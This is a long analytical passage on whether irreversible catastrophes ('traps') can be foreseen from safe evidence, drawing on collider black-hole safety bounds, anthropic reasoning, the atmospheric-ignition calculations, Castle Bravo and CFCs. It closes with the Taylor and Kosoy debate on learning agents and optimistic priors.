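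Most microscopic black holes would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Electric forces would stop a charged black hole inside the Earth if its mass were below about 7 TeV, and inside the Sun if it were heavier. Both bodies would have collected such black holes from cosmic rays for billions of years, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun is evidence that charged black holes are not dangerous. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity and would hit about one particle while crossing the Earth. If a cosmic ray produced one with a mass of 14 TeV, the heaviest the LHC could make, it would start with about 7,000 times its rest energy and fly straight through both the Earth and the Sun. Most neutral black holes made at the LHC would also escape into space, but a few might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

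This scenario requires black holes to lose their charge without evaporating, although similar quantum effects cause both. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. They still looked for bodies dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole, because the Earth and the Sun provided no evidence about the scenario.

A white dwarf, the remnant of a burnt-out star, packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. Whether it stops a black hole depends on how much matter lies along the black hole's path. With six spacetime dimensions, stopping the heaviest black hole takes $6.5\times10^{15}$ grams per square centimetre. A path through the centre of a white dwarf with the Sun's mass crosses twice that, $13\times10^{15}$. A path through the Earth crosses only about $10^{10}$, which is too little by a factor of more than half a million.

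Enough black holes must also form there. Giddings and Mangano made the unfavorable assumption that all high-energy cosmic rays are iron nuclei, whose energy is spread over 56 protons and neutrons. Even so, they calculated that a suitable white dwarf would capture more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. The star's magnetic field must also be weak, because a strong one drains energy from cosmic rays before they arrive. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable stars. One of them, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the mass of the Sun and is at least a billion years old.

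They then compared the fastest plausible growth of a trapped black hole in the Earth with the slowest in a white dwarf. With six dimensions, the black hole could consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years, but by their formulas it would consume a white dwarf in only about a thousand. With seven dimensions, the Earth would last at least six billion years, longer than the five billion or so that the solar system has left, while the star would last at most about 80 million. With eight or more, the Earth would last around 100 billion years.

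The result depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole in the Earth grows too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs that astronomers observe. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at every distance.

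White dwarfs can't stop the heaviest black holes if there are eight or more dimensions, but neutron stars can, because they are far denser. Known neutron stars have magnetic fields strong enough to weaken incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars that orbit a companion star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which would then fly into the neutron star unaffected by the magnetic field. The black hole would consume the neutron star in about ten million years at most, yet some of these pairs are a billion years old. The neutron-star bound is weaker if the most energetic cosmic rays are mainly heavy nuclei. It also matters less than the white-dwarf bound, because with eight or more dimensions the Earth would outlast the Sun even with such a black hole inside it.

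### Whether our own survival counts

An objection to using the Earth's survival as evidence is that nobody could have observed anything else. Suppose P1 implies that cosmic rays destroy 99 per cent of Earth-like planets within 4.5 billion years, while P2 implies that they destroy none. An outsider who picked such a planet at random and found it intact would have evidence against P1, with a likelihood ratio of 0.01. But people living on a planet would find it intact under either theory, so if they take their own existence as given, the likelihood ratio is 1.

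*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the problem with a single past catastrophe that had a probability $P$ of happening and would have left a probability $Q$ that humans still appeared. By Bayes' rule, given that we exist, the probability that it happened is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If $P$ is ½ and $Q$ is 0.01, this is about 1 per cent. An event with a 50 per cent chance of happening would therefore almost always be missing from our past, and we could infer little from its absence about how likely it is in future.

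Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoid this effect by using objects whose destruction wouldn't have prevented us from existing. All the planets from Mercury to Neptune have lasted 4.6 billion years without collapsing or turning into strange matter. Astronomers have also seen distant planets pass intact in front of their stars, and know of stars more than ten billion years old. This evidence could mislead us if a destroyed planet emitted particles that then destroyed the Earth, because we wouldn't survive to see other planets destroyed. But if such a chain reaction spread more slowly than light, we would see dark spheres in the sky before it reached us.

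The white dwarfs are good evidence for the same reason. We would still be here if a black hole had consumed WD1236-495, so its survival can count against dangerous black holes. The LHC was colliding protons at a total of 8 TeV by 2012, but its safe operation is weaker evidence because a trapped black hole might take tens of thousands of years to do any harm.

The objection is most serious for vacuum decay. A bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach us at the same moment as any light from it, so we can't observe a region that vacuum decay has destroyed. The $10^{47}$ collisions in our past light cone are therefore much weaker evidence than so many collisions would otherwise be.

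Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose disasters destroy regions of space at random, with an average wait of $\tau$. The fraction of regions that survive until time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$. If $f(t)$ is the rate at which habitable planets would form without disasters, observers should find formation dates distributed as

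$$f^*(t)\propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ were one billion years, a region would be only about 2 per cent as likely to survive for 9.1 billion years as for 5.1 billion. Nearly all observers would live on older planets, and a planet as young as ours would be a surprising place to find oneself. Using an estimate of how planet formation changed over time, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that $\tau$ is more than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and more than 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence. They took from the RHIC review that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. A natural rate of at most one per billion years then limits the annual risk from accelerators to

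$$\frac{1}{10^3\times10^9}=10^{-12}.$$

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that their formula works only if a disaster is as effective at preventing planets from forming as at destroying existing ones. Most of the disasters they discuss don't meet this condition. For example, hostile robots that colonize space would probably attack existing planets instead of waiting billions of years for new ones. But vacuum decay does seem to meet it, since no habitable planet could form inside a bubble that had destroyed ordinary matter. The objection therefore limits the argument to vacuum decay, where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed it, since other planets and old stars provide separate evidence about strangelets and black holes.

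Their bound of $10^{-12}$ a year is also much weaker than the original $2\times10^{-36}$, and whether it is low enough depends on the stakes. With eight billion people alive, it implies at most 0.008 expected deaths a year. If human extinction would also prevent $10^{16}$ future lives, the expected loss is at most about 10,000 lives a year.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

All these bounds assume that the arguments behind them are correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability given that the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If $A$ means that the argument is sound, the total probability of disaster is

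$$P(\text{disaster})=P(\text{disaster}\mid A)\,P(A)+P(\text{disaster}\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose a sound argument leaves a risk of one in a billion, but it has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and in that case the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times0.999+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-6}.$$

The total risk is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the calculated risk from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-36}$ would barely change the total.

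Jaffe and colleagues estimated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be at least $10^{22}$ times too weak to matter, and called a machine where it would be strong "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Within a decade, other physicists were considering how to deal with black holes that the LHC might produce. RHIC was still safe, but the estimate depended on an ordinary theory of gravity that might not hold at short distances.

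*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticizes this pattern more generally, arguing that as theoretical physics undermined one safety argument, physicists replaced it with another. It also reports that John Ellis, a coauthor of CERN's 2008 review, said in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and called their result a "foregone conclusion". This is a reason to think the safety arguments are more likely to be flawed, because reviewers who are sure of the answer may check less carefully. But as the article acknowledges, it doesn't show that the LHC is dangerous.

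A second argument helps most if it can't fail for the same reasons as the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. But if they share an assumption, a mistake in it could make both unsound. Hawking radiation and the survival of white dwarfs are fairly independent grounds for thinking that black holes made in colliders are harmless, because Giddings and Mangano's argument from white dwarfs doesn't rely on Hawking radiation.

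The evidence from elsewhere was strong here mainly because cosmic rays had already caused nearly the same collisions many times, and we could see that nothing had happened. This also makes the argument less sensitive to mistakes, because many errors affect natural and artificial collisions alike. If black holes grew ten times faster than Giddings and Mangano calculated, they would consume both the Earth and white dwarfs sooner, so the survival of old white dwarfs would be even stronger evidence against such black holes. The number of natural collisions also leaves room for error. Even if the calculated number of captured black holes were a thousand times too high, a suitable white dwarf would still have caught about 500 in a billion years, and one is enough to destroy it.

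The argument is weakest where the two experiments differ. A white dwarf has to stop a black hole that arrives at nearly the speed of light, whereas the Earth would only have to hold one that was already slow. With six dimensions, a white dwarf of the Sun's mass has only about twice the matter needed to stop the heaviest black hole, so the black hole would pass through if the calculation overestimated the star's stopping power by a factor of three. A white dwarf with 1.2 times the Sun's mass has nearly six times the matter needed, and astronomers know of several that have survived for at least 100 million years.

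## Bomb tests and CFCs: what known science foresaw and missed

Cosmic rays had caused collisions like those in particle colliders many times before colliders were built, but the physicists who designed the first atomic bomb knew of no natural event that had heated air as their bomb would. They had to judge from theory and related measurements whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Later, experts badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, and foresaw only part of the damage that CFCs would do to the ozone layer. In each case, we can check what evidence was safely available and when anyone used it.

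### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Edward Teller warned a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942 that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The energy from fusion would heat the air nearby, and the burning might spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that Hans Bethe, who headed the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated the probability as very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer still took a train to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they needed further experiments.

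Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in a classified report in 1946. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion at least as fast as it loses energy. For each nitrogen nucleus, the gain per second is

$$G=\tfrac12\,N\,\langle\sigma v\rangle\,Q,$$

where $N$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, $v$ is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and $Q$ is the energy from one reaction. The cross section $\sigma$ is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, and the brackets denote an average over all the speeds at a given temperature.

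Nobody had measured $\sigma$ for nitrogen, so the three physicists used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is $10^{-24}$ square centimetres), as if every contact led to a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction gave the air 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought possible. At a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than a hundred billion degrees, their formula gives a gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second per nucleus.

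The loss comes from the electrons, which take energy from hot nuclei and radiate it as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the air hot. Konopinski and his coauthors called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter and reached a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. At that temperature, a reaction rate 60 per cent higher than they assumed would have lowered it to about 1.

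However, they thought no bomb then under consideration could create those conditions. A bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air, because the products of fusion would escape from a smaller hot region before giving up enough energy. By their figures, that would take the complete fission of about 1,500 kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into heating the air. The yield would be about 30 megatons of TNT, some 1,500 times that of the first bomb. They estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air.

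They noted that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. But in a large hot region, X-rays on their way out would collide with fast electrons and carry off more of the electrons' energy. This process, a form of Compton scattering, would add a further margin of safety.

They also considered hydrogen in steam from the oceans, and further reactions set off by the products of the first ones. Physicists had measured how readily nitrogen reacts with neutrons and alpha particles, and even the highest values were only about an eighth of a barn. These laboratory measurements were clues in the sense used so far.

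The three physicists still couldn't rule out a more complicated way for the air to burn, and they thought even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They concluded it was unreasonable to expect the burning to spread, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable".

### What physicists knew before the first test

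The first atomic bomb was tested at Trinity in July 1945, a year before the report. Some popular accounts wrongly date the report to early 1945, which would have meant that its safety factors informed the decision to go ahead. The calculations behind it did start earlier. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown at Los Alamos that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible". Bethe was speaking 46 years after the test, so his memory is good evidence that someone did the work, but not of how large a margin the physicists had calculated.

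They also had a tested theory. In 1938, Teller and George Gamow developed a way to calculate reaction rates in stars. The method combines the range of speeds nuclei have at a given temperature with the small chance that two nuclei penetrate the electrical repulsion between them. Physicists could therefore use what they had learned from starlight and laboratory experiments to judge an explosion nobody had seen.

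According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody had directly measured the relevant fusion reactions before Trinity, so the physicists couldn't completely rule out igniting the atmosphere. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

A safe experiment became possible several years later, in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could fire nitrogen nuclei at one another. One of the experimenters, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the results mattered. The experiments showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his coauthors had assumed. A nuclear explosion heats the air only to a few million degrees, at which nuclei very rarely get through their mutual repulsion.

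The Oak Ridge measurements became more important as bombs grew. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than the 30 megatons in the earlier calculation, so physicists could no longer rely only on bombs being too small to ignite the atmosphere. The atmosphere didn't ignite, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, as is the Earth's survival of cosmic rays, and the measurements don't share this weakness.

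This episode supports the modest version of the claim about clues. Physicists who understood stars and nuclei had good reason to think ignition very unlikely before they risked it. But they went ahead without the measurement that Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary, and they relied on assumptions that a safe experiment tested only afterwards.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

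Castle Bravo shows how wrong experts could be about a device they had designed. It wasn't a trap for humanity as a whole, since it left nearly all of humanity's long-term value intact.

The usual explanation of the error is an ideal example of a missed clue. The bomb's fuel contained lithium, about 40 per cent of it lithium-6 and most of the rest the heavier lithium-7. Nuclear Weapon Archive says that the designers expected lithium-7 to be essentially inert. But when a fast neutron from fusion hits it, it can split:

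$$n+{}^{7}\mathrm{Li}\;\to\;{}^{3}\mathrm{H}+{}^{4}\mathrm{He}+n .$$

The first product is tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, so on this account the bomb made extra fuel for itself as it exploded.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, indicate that lithium-7 added little to the yield. At their request, a physicist at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, checked this independently and got similar results. The paper doesn't give the details of these calculations, so outsiders can't repeat them, but agreement between two laboratories is much better evidence than a story copied from book to book. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described materials at extreme pressure, and say we may never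 fully understand the cause.

They agree that scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. One of the first papers on its reactions with fast neutrons, published on the day of the test, gave a cross-section of about 0.05 barns for one of the reactions that produce tritium. By July, Los Alamos had estimated 0.325 ± 0.075 barns for 14 MeV neutrons. The modern value is 0.302 barns.

The July estimate relied mostly on existing measurements. Physicists had put a neutron source at the center of a lithium sphere and compared the neutrons that came out with those from the bare source. Later in 1954, another researcher confirmed the result by exposing lithium to fast neutrons, extracting the tritium and counting its radioactive decays. This method needed only half a gram of material. Strong sources of 14-MeV neutrons had been scarce until about 1953, but Bates and Chadwick think that by 1954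 physicists knew enough about lithium-7 to expect it to produce tritium.

A safe laboratory measurement could therefore have revealed the reaction before the test, but if Bates and Chadwick are right, the designers would still have predicted far too small an explosion. If the error lay in how they described materials under pressure, a different experiment might have exposed it, but someone would first have had to suspect that part of the calculation.

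This makes Castle Bravo more worrying than the popular story does. Experts who overlook one number can look it up next time, but seventy years later, specialists at the laboratory that designed the bomb still don't know what went wrong. For decades, some of them believed an explanation that seems to be wrong.

The test doesn't tell us how often experts make such errors, because it became famous for going wrong. But it does suggest how large a margin a prediction needs. The yield was about 2.5 times a prediction of 6 megatons, so a limit that the designers expected to stay below by a factor of two would not have held. The ignition argument was safer because Konopinski and his coauthors deliberately exaggerated the danger, whereas the Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately. Even so, an error of 2.5 in the wrong direction would exceed the smallest safety factor of 1.6. The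 physicists needed their second argument, that bombs couldn't reach such temperatures, as well as the comparison of gains and losses. (A flaw in both arguments at once would be another matter, as the collider reviews showed.)

### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs seemed like ideal chemicals. They were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and they hardly reacted with anything, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland realized that this last property was dangerous. Since almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from much of the Sun's ultraviolet light:

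$$\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_3}\to\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O_2},\qquad \mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O}\to\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_2}.$$

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the cycle and can repeat it thousands of times, so a small amount of CFC can destroy a large amount of ozone.

Chemists could study each of these steps in a laboratory, so nobody had to damage the ozone layer to learn that CFCs would do so. Molina and Rowland predicted the damage before anyone had detected it. At a press conference, they warned that even a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans for cosmetics and similar products. Industry resisted, and according to History of Information's *Rowland & Molina Suggest that CFCs Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the chairman of DuPont, a major CFC producer, called the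 theory "a science fiction tale".

Their theory didn't predict the worst damage. In 1985, a British team led by Joseph Farman reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone* reports a loss of up to 40 per cent, after a decline that began in the early 1970s. Models that included only reactions between gases couldn't explain such a large loss in one region.

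As BBVA OpenMind recounts, the American researcher Susan Solomon provided the explanation the following year. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in compounds that don't attack ozone. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, clouds form there, and two of these compounds react on the cloud particles:

$$\mathrm{HCl}+\mathrm{ClONO_2}\to\mathrm{Cl_2}+\mathrm{HNO_3}.$$

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the $\mathrm{Cl_2}$ into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone quickly.

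In 1974, chemists correctly predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but not where the loss would be greatest or how fast it would happen. Their models left out reactions on ice surfaces, which a laboratory can test as safely as reactions between gases. An agent relying on those models would have been right to worry about CFCs, but would have overestimated how much time it had.

### Taylor and Kosoy on what the ban proves

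In 2018, Taylor cited CFCs, along with nuclear deterrence, as proof that people avoid traps by thinking and not just by learning. Dealing with CFCs took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in one lifetime. She doubted that a typical learning algorithm would have got the right answer.

The disagreement was partly about the word "learning", by which Kosoy meant only that an agent starts out not knowing its environment. Her definition allows any amount of thinking. But she also questioned the CFC example. She wrote that a small group couldn't easily destroy humanity with CFCs and that, as far as she knew, people had acted only when some damage was already apparent. She contrasted this with risks that people must handle correctly on the first try.

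The dates support each of them in part.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their prediction |
| June 1975 | Johnson Wax announces that it will stop using CFCs in its spray cans |
| January 1978 | Sweden bans CFCs in spray cans |
| March 1978 | The United States announces a ban on most CFC spray cans |
| 1985 | Farman's team reports the Antarctic ozone loss |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs internationally |
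| 1 January 1989 | The Protocol comes into force |

Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) calls Sweden the first country to regulate CFCs, though other accounts put the United States first. Singer's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States* (2023) dates the American ban to 17 March 1978. Both bans came about seven years before the report from Antarctica, so Kosoy was wrong that people acted only after visible damage. Taylor was right that a prediction alone had led a company and then governments to act.

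But the early bans covered the uses of CFCs that were easiest to give up. People could do without CFCs in hairspray, but there was no adequate substitute for them in refrigerators and air conditioners. EBSCO reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency discussed a total ban but took no action, partly for this reason. Governments adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, but the binding international limits came two years later, after the Antarctic discovery. Kosoy's account fits those limits well. Governments might still have agreed to them without the discovery, because negotiations had been under way since the early 1980s.

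Her point about first tries holds whatever the order of events. CFCs stay in the air for decades, but scientists expect the ozone layer to recover slowly over this century. One more year of emissions made the damage worse without making it permanent, so it wasn't a trap in Kosoy's sense. People could underestimate the danger in 1974, discover the hole in 1985 and still correct the mistake. The CFC case shows that people can foresee a danger through safe experiments, but not that they would have done enough if the first large loss of ozone had been irreversible.

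### Clues that exist, clues people notice and clues they act on

In learning theory, an agent takes full account of each observation immediately and follows its policy without delay. People may have evidence for years before they see what it implies, and may then take years more to act on it.

The measurements of neutrons passing through lithium are a clue of the first kind. By early 1954 they contained enough information for a good estimate of how much tritium lithium-7 produces, but nobody made that estimate until July, so the clue couldn't change any decision before then. A Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power would have worked out the answer at once, but people had to decide that the question was worth their time. Even plentiful evidence about a trap can therefore fail to protect people if they don't analyze it in time.

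By contrast, people had noticed by 1942 that evidence about nitrogen was missing, when Compton and Oppenheimer concluded that more experiments were necessary. Knowing which evidence is missing is useful even before anyone obtains it, because it shows how much a decision depends on theory. Trinity went ahead on the theory, which turned out to be right, but the measurements at Oak Ridge would have come too late to help if it had been wrong.

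Molina and Rowland's clue had to pass from chemists to companies and governments, and each had its own reasons for delay. Suppose the ozone layer would have collapsed permanently unless the world agreed to limit CFCs within ten years of Molina and Rowland's prediction. People would have noticed the clue in time, and the spray-can bans would have come six years before the deadline, but the Montreal Protocol would have come three years too late.

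## Evolution and human history as a record of avoided traps

Mutation has produced new gene sequences for about four billion years, and people have tried new foods, tools and substances for about 300,000. In 2018, Kosoy asked why no gene sequence had ever destroyed all life on Earth. She could think of almost no answer except that "it's hard to cause a lot of destruction". This is the strongest general argument for the claim about clues, because it suggests that our world has features that make traps rare or visible in advance.

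### How much a long survival can prove

If an activity has the same small probability $\lambda$ of destroying everything each year, the chance of surviving $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This is below 5 per cent if $\lambda$ is more than about $3/T$, so surviving for $T$ years is fairly good evidence that the yearly risk is below $3/T$.

| Activity | Years without total destruction | Limit on the yearly risk |
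|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 4 billion | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| Human life | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Possession of nuclear weapons | 81 | 1 in 27 |

Past survival limits the estimated risk of traps most tightly for blind mutation and only very loosely for nuclear weapons. Even these limits are too optimistic, because survivors can only observe histories in which they survived. The same problem applies to inferring safety from the Earth's past exposure to cosmic rays.

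Taylor replied that most species have gone extinct. If what matters is that some life continues, the loss of a species is a recoverable mistake, since other species take its place, but it is final for the species itself. Evolution's record of avoiding traps is poor by the standard Taylor applied to humans. She said she wouldn't be satisfied if all humans died, or 99 per cent of them, even if the survivors could rebuild or other intelligent life could evolve.

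Kosoy argued that humanity has survived because one person or a small group can't easily lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try something unusual together. Most experiments therefore endanger only the experimenters. She compared human history to learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. Taylor objected that people would then have to know at birth what earlier generations had learned, and instead described history as "data summarization, model building, and intertemporal communication". Kosoy thought this took the comparison too literally, since people learn from earlier generations much more easily than they could rediscover the same things. Kosoy's comparison works for dangers like a poisonous mushroom, where one person's death warns the rest, but not for an action that would kill everyone at once.

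### Taylor's list of features

Taylor offered nine features of our universe that help people avoid traps, as a starting point for a theory she didn't yet have.

Physical laws are the same at all times and places, so an agent can expect an untried action to work like similar processes elsewhere. Someone who has seen wood burn in one valley can infer that a wooden house in the next valley would burn too. The laws are also local, meaning that an event directly affects only what is next to it. A chemist predicting what a flask of chemicals will do needs to know about the flask and whatever reaches it, but not about the rest of the planet. These two features make evidence about an unfamiliar reaction easier to find, but they do not make the reaction safe.

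The predictable effects of an action also tend to stay nearby and fade, mostly into heat, so an agent can infer that an arbitrary action, such as shouting in a field, probably won't do lasting damage far away. Taylor counts even the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance eventually changes the weather, as support for this. Since nobody can predict how a particular wingbeat will change the weather, an agent can treat the effect as random noise. The dangerous exceptions are processes that drive their own growth, such as fires, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If every fission causes two more, the eightieth doubling alone splits about half a kilogram of uranium. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere were asking whether the burning would die out or sustain itself.

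Some effects fade only partly and leave a statistical trace. Years after an earthquake, the effects that remain depend roughly on how much production stopped and how much health people lost. An agent can therefore judge an untried action by a few such totals, without tracing every consequence.

Small systems often behave like large ones. In Taylor's example, a city resembles a nation, so a government could test a policy in one city and infer its national effects. This inference fails when something new happens at a larger scale. For example, a one-kilogram ball of uranium-235 is stable, but a sixty-kilogram ball sustains a chain reaction.

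Taylor's other features involve agents. When a small change to a system does have large and predictable effects, as in a computer, someone has often built and maintained that system. An agent facing an unfamiliar control panel can therefore infer that somebody probably understands the buttons, and can look for that person or a manual. A child whose parents have made the house safe can infer that the objects within reach are mostly harmless. If many copies of an agent try different strategies, each can learn from the others' failures, while the successful copies take over the resources of those that failed. This protects the group only from traps that don't reach every copy.

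Genes also carry information, because natural selection kept those that helped ancestors survive and reproduce. A person can treat an inborn disgust at rotten meat as evidence about meat they have never tasted. Taylor adds that AI developers will similarly give their systems priors they expect to be useful.

But inherited responses can mislead an animal when its surroundings change. National Geographic (2013) describes Cuban tree frogs that try to eat Christmas lights because natural selection gave them a tendency to attack glowing things. Biologists call such cases evolutionary traps, a broader use of the word that includes mistakes that only waste time. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* links these errors to population decline, but notes that some animals respond well to new conditions at once and that learning can help others escape. So an inborn response is a good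 clue only where conditions resemble those in which it evolved.

### Why the protection weakens with power

Kosoy thought the list was reasonable overall. In her view, locality, dissipation and the presence of many agents make the world "effectively reversible" for humanity, as long as nobody applies too much optimization power. She suggested measuring that power partly by how far an agent's behavior departs from some baseline.

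A simple version of this measure shows how the protection weakens. Suppose the baseline behavior leads into a trap with probability $\varepsilon$, and a new policy makes no course of behavior more than $k$ times as probable as it was under the baseline. Then

$$P(\text{trap under the new policy})\le k\,\varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $k$ is 1,000, the risk is at most 0.1 per cent. If $k$ is a million, the bound is 1 and provides no protection. An agent that searches through a huge number of plans and picks one makes that plan far more probable than random behavior would. Shuffling metals at random would practically never produce an atomic bomb, but physicists who set out to make one succeeded within a few years. Life's long survival under evolution is therefore strong evidence about the risks of undirected action, but much weaker evidence about what physicists can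 safely do.

### Kosoy's layers

A powerful agent could still be safe if it knew enough. Kosoy tried to state this as a condition on the world, using a sequence of learners $A_0, A_1, A_2,\dots$ in which each is more powerful than the last. Her example is evolution, then humanity, then an individual or small group. The condition has these parts:

1. The learner $A_0$ falls into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per step.
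2. It runs for $T_0$ steps, few enough that $\varepsilon_0T_0$ is far below 1. Then $A_1$ takes over, and once it has taken account of what $A_0$ observed, its own rate is at most $\varepsilon_1$.
3. The same holds for $A_2$ and every later learner.

Suppose each rate is one in a million and each learner runs for 10,000 steps. The risk from one layer is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 1\%,$$

and over three layers it is about 3 per cent. The inherited observations matter a great deal. If $A_1$ would fall into traps at a rate of one in a thousand without them, its chance of surviving its 10,000 steps would be only about one in 22,000.

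The total risk also depends on the number of layers. If each layer carries a 1 per cent risk, a hundred layers carry a total risk of 63 per cent. In an endless sequence, the risk per layer has to shrink to keep the total low. For instance, if it starts at 1 per cent and halves with each layer, the total stays below 2 per cent.

Kosoy hoped that the world's division into scales might explain why the condition holds. People could study everyday objects without knowing what matter is like at the smallest scales, and that study later gave them the tools to investigate atoms. She speculated that agents might safely learn the early levels of such a hierarchy, and that what they learned there would let them predict any traps in the later levels.

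Taylor doubted that humanity could fully explore its present level, since this would include starting nuclear wars to test theories about deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy answered that people already know from earlier levels that nuclear war is a bad idea, so they don't need to test it. This is a good answer about starting a war deliberately, but it is less convincing about deterrence, because a government also has to predict how an opponent would react in a crisis that has never happened. Taylor believed that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought.

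A deeper problem, as Kosoy conceded, is that the condition may require no more than a learnable prior. For any learnable class of environments, some algorithm does well in all of them. If a theorist chooses that algorithm as the base policy, the base policy avoids the traps by definition.

Kosoy suggested restricting the base policy, perhaps by limiting how much computation it can use. This makes the condition a claim that could be false. For example, mutation and selection, which involve no planning, could have turned out to destroy all life often, but evolution's record suggests that they rarely do. That record concerns only $A_0$, however. To apply the condition to a new and more powerful learner, someone would have to estimate, before it had run for long, how often it falls into traps, and the condition doesn't provide a way to do that.

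### The optimistic prior

Kosoy also proposed building the assumption of a favorable world into the agent's prior. The two-button panel introduced a simplified version of her equation. The full version is

$$\xi(\mu)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\xi_0(\mu)\,\exp\!\Big(\beta\big[V_\mu(\pi^{\xi}_{\theta})-V_\mu(\pi^{\mu})\big]\Big).$$

As with the panel, environment $\mu$ loses more weight the greater the agent's regret there, which is the negative of the difference in square brackets. $V_\mu(\pi^\mu)$ is the best value attainable in $\mu$, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. The full version adds random departures from the best action, with $\theta$ controlling their size, so $V_\mu(\pi^\xi_\theta)$ is the value in $\mu$ of acting on the optimistic prior with those departures.

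The random departures make the agent expect some room for error. If it walks beside a cliff and steps the wrong way on 1 per cent of turns, it will almost certainly fall over a long enough horizon, so its regret is close to 1. With $\beta=10$, this divides that environment's weight by about 22,000.

Kosoy applied the idea to Taylor's agent with a 5 per cent credence that nuclear war is beneficial. She expected the agent to discard that hypothesis or give it very little weight, because the agent's initial policy is peaceful and would do badly if the hypothesis were true. Suppose peace is worth ½ either way, while war is worth 1 if beneficial and 0 if harmful. If we ignore the random departures, the peaceful agent has a regret of ½ if war is beneficial. With $\beta=10$, that regret reduces the probability that war is beneficial from 5 per cent to about 0.035 per cent.

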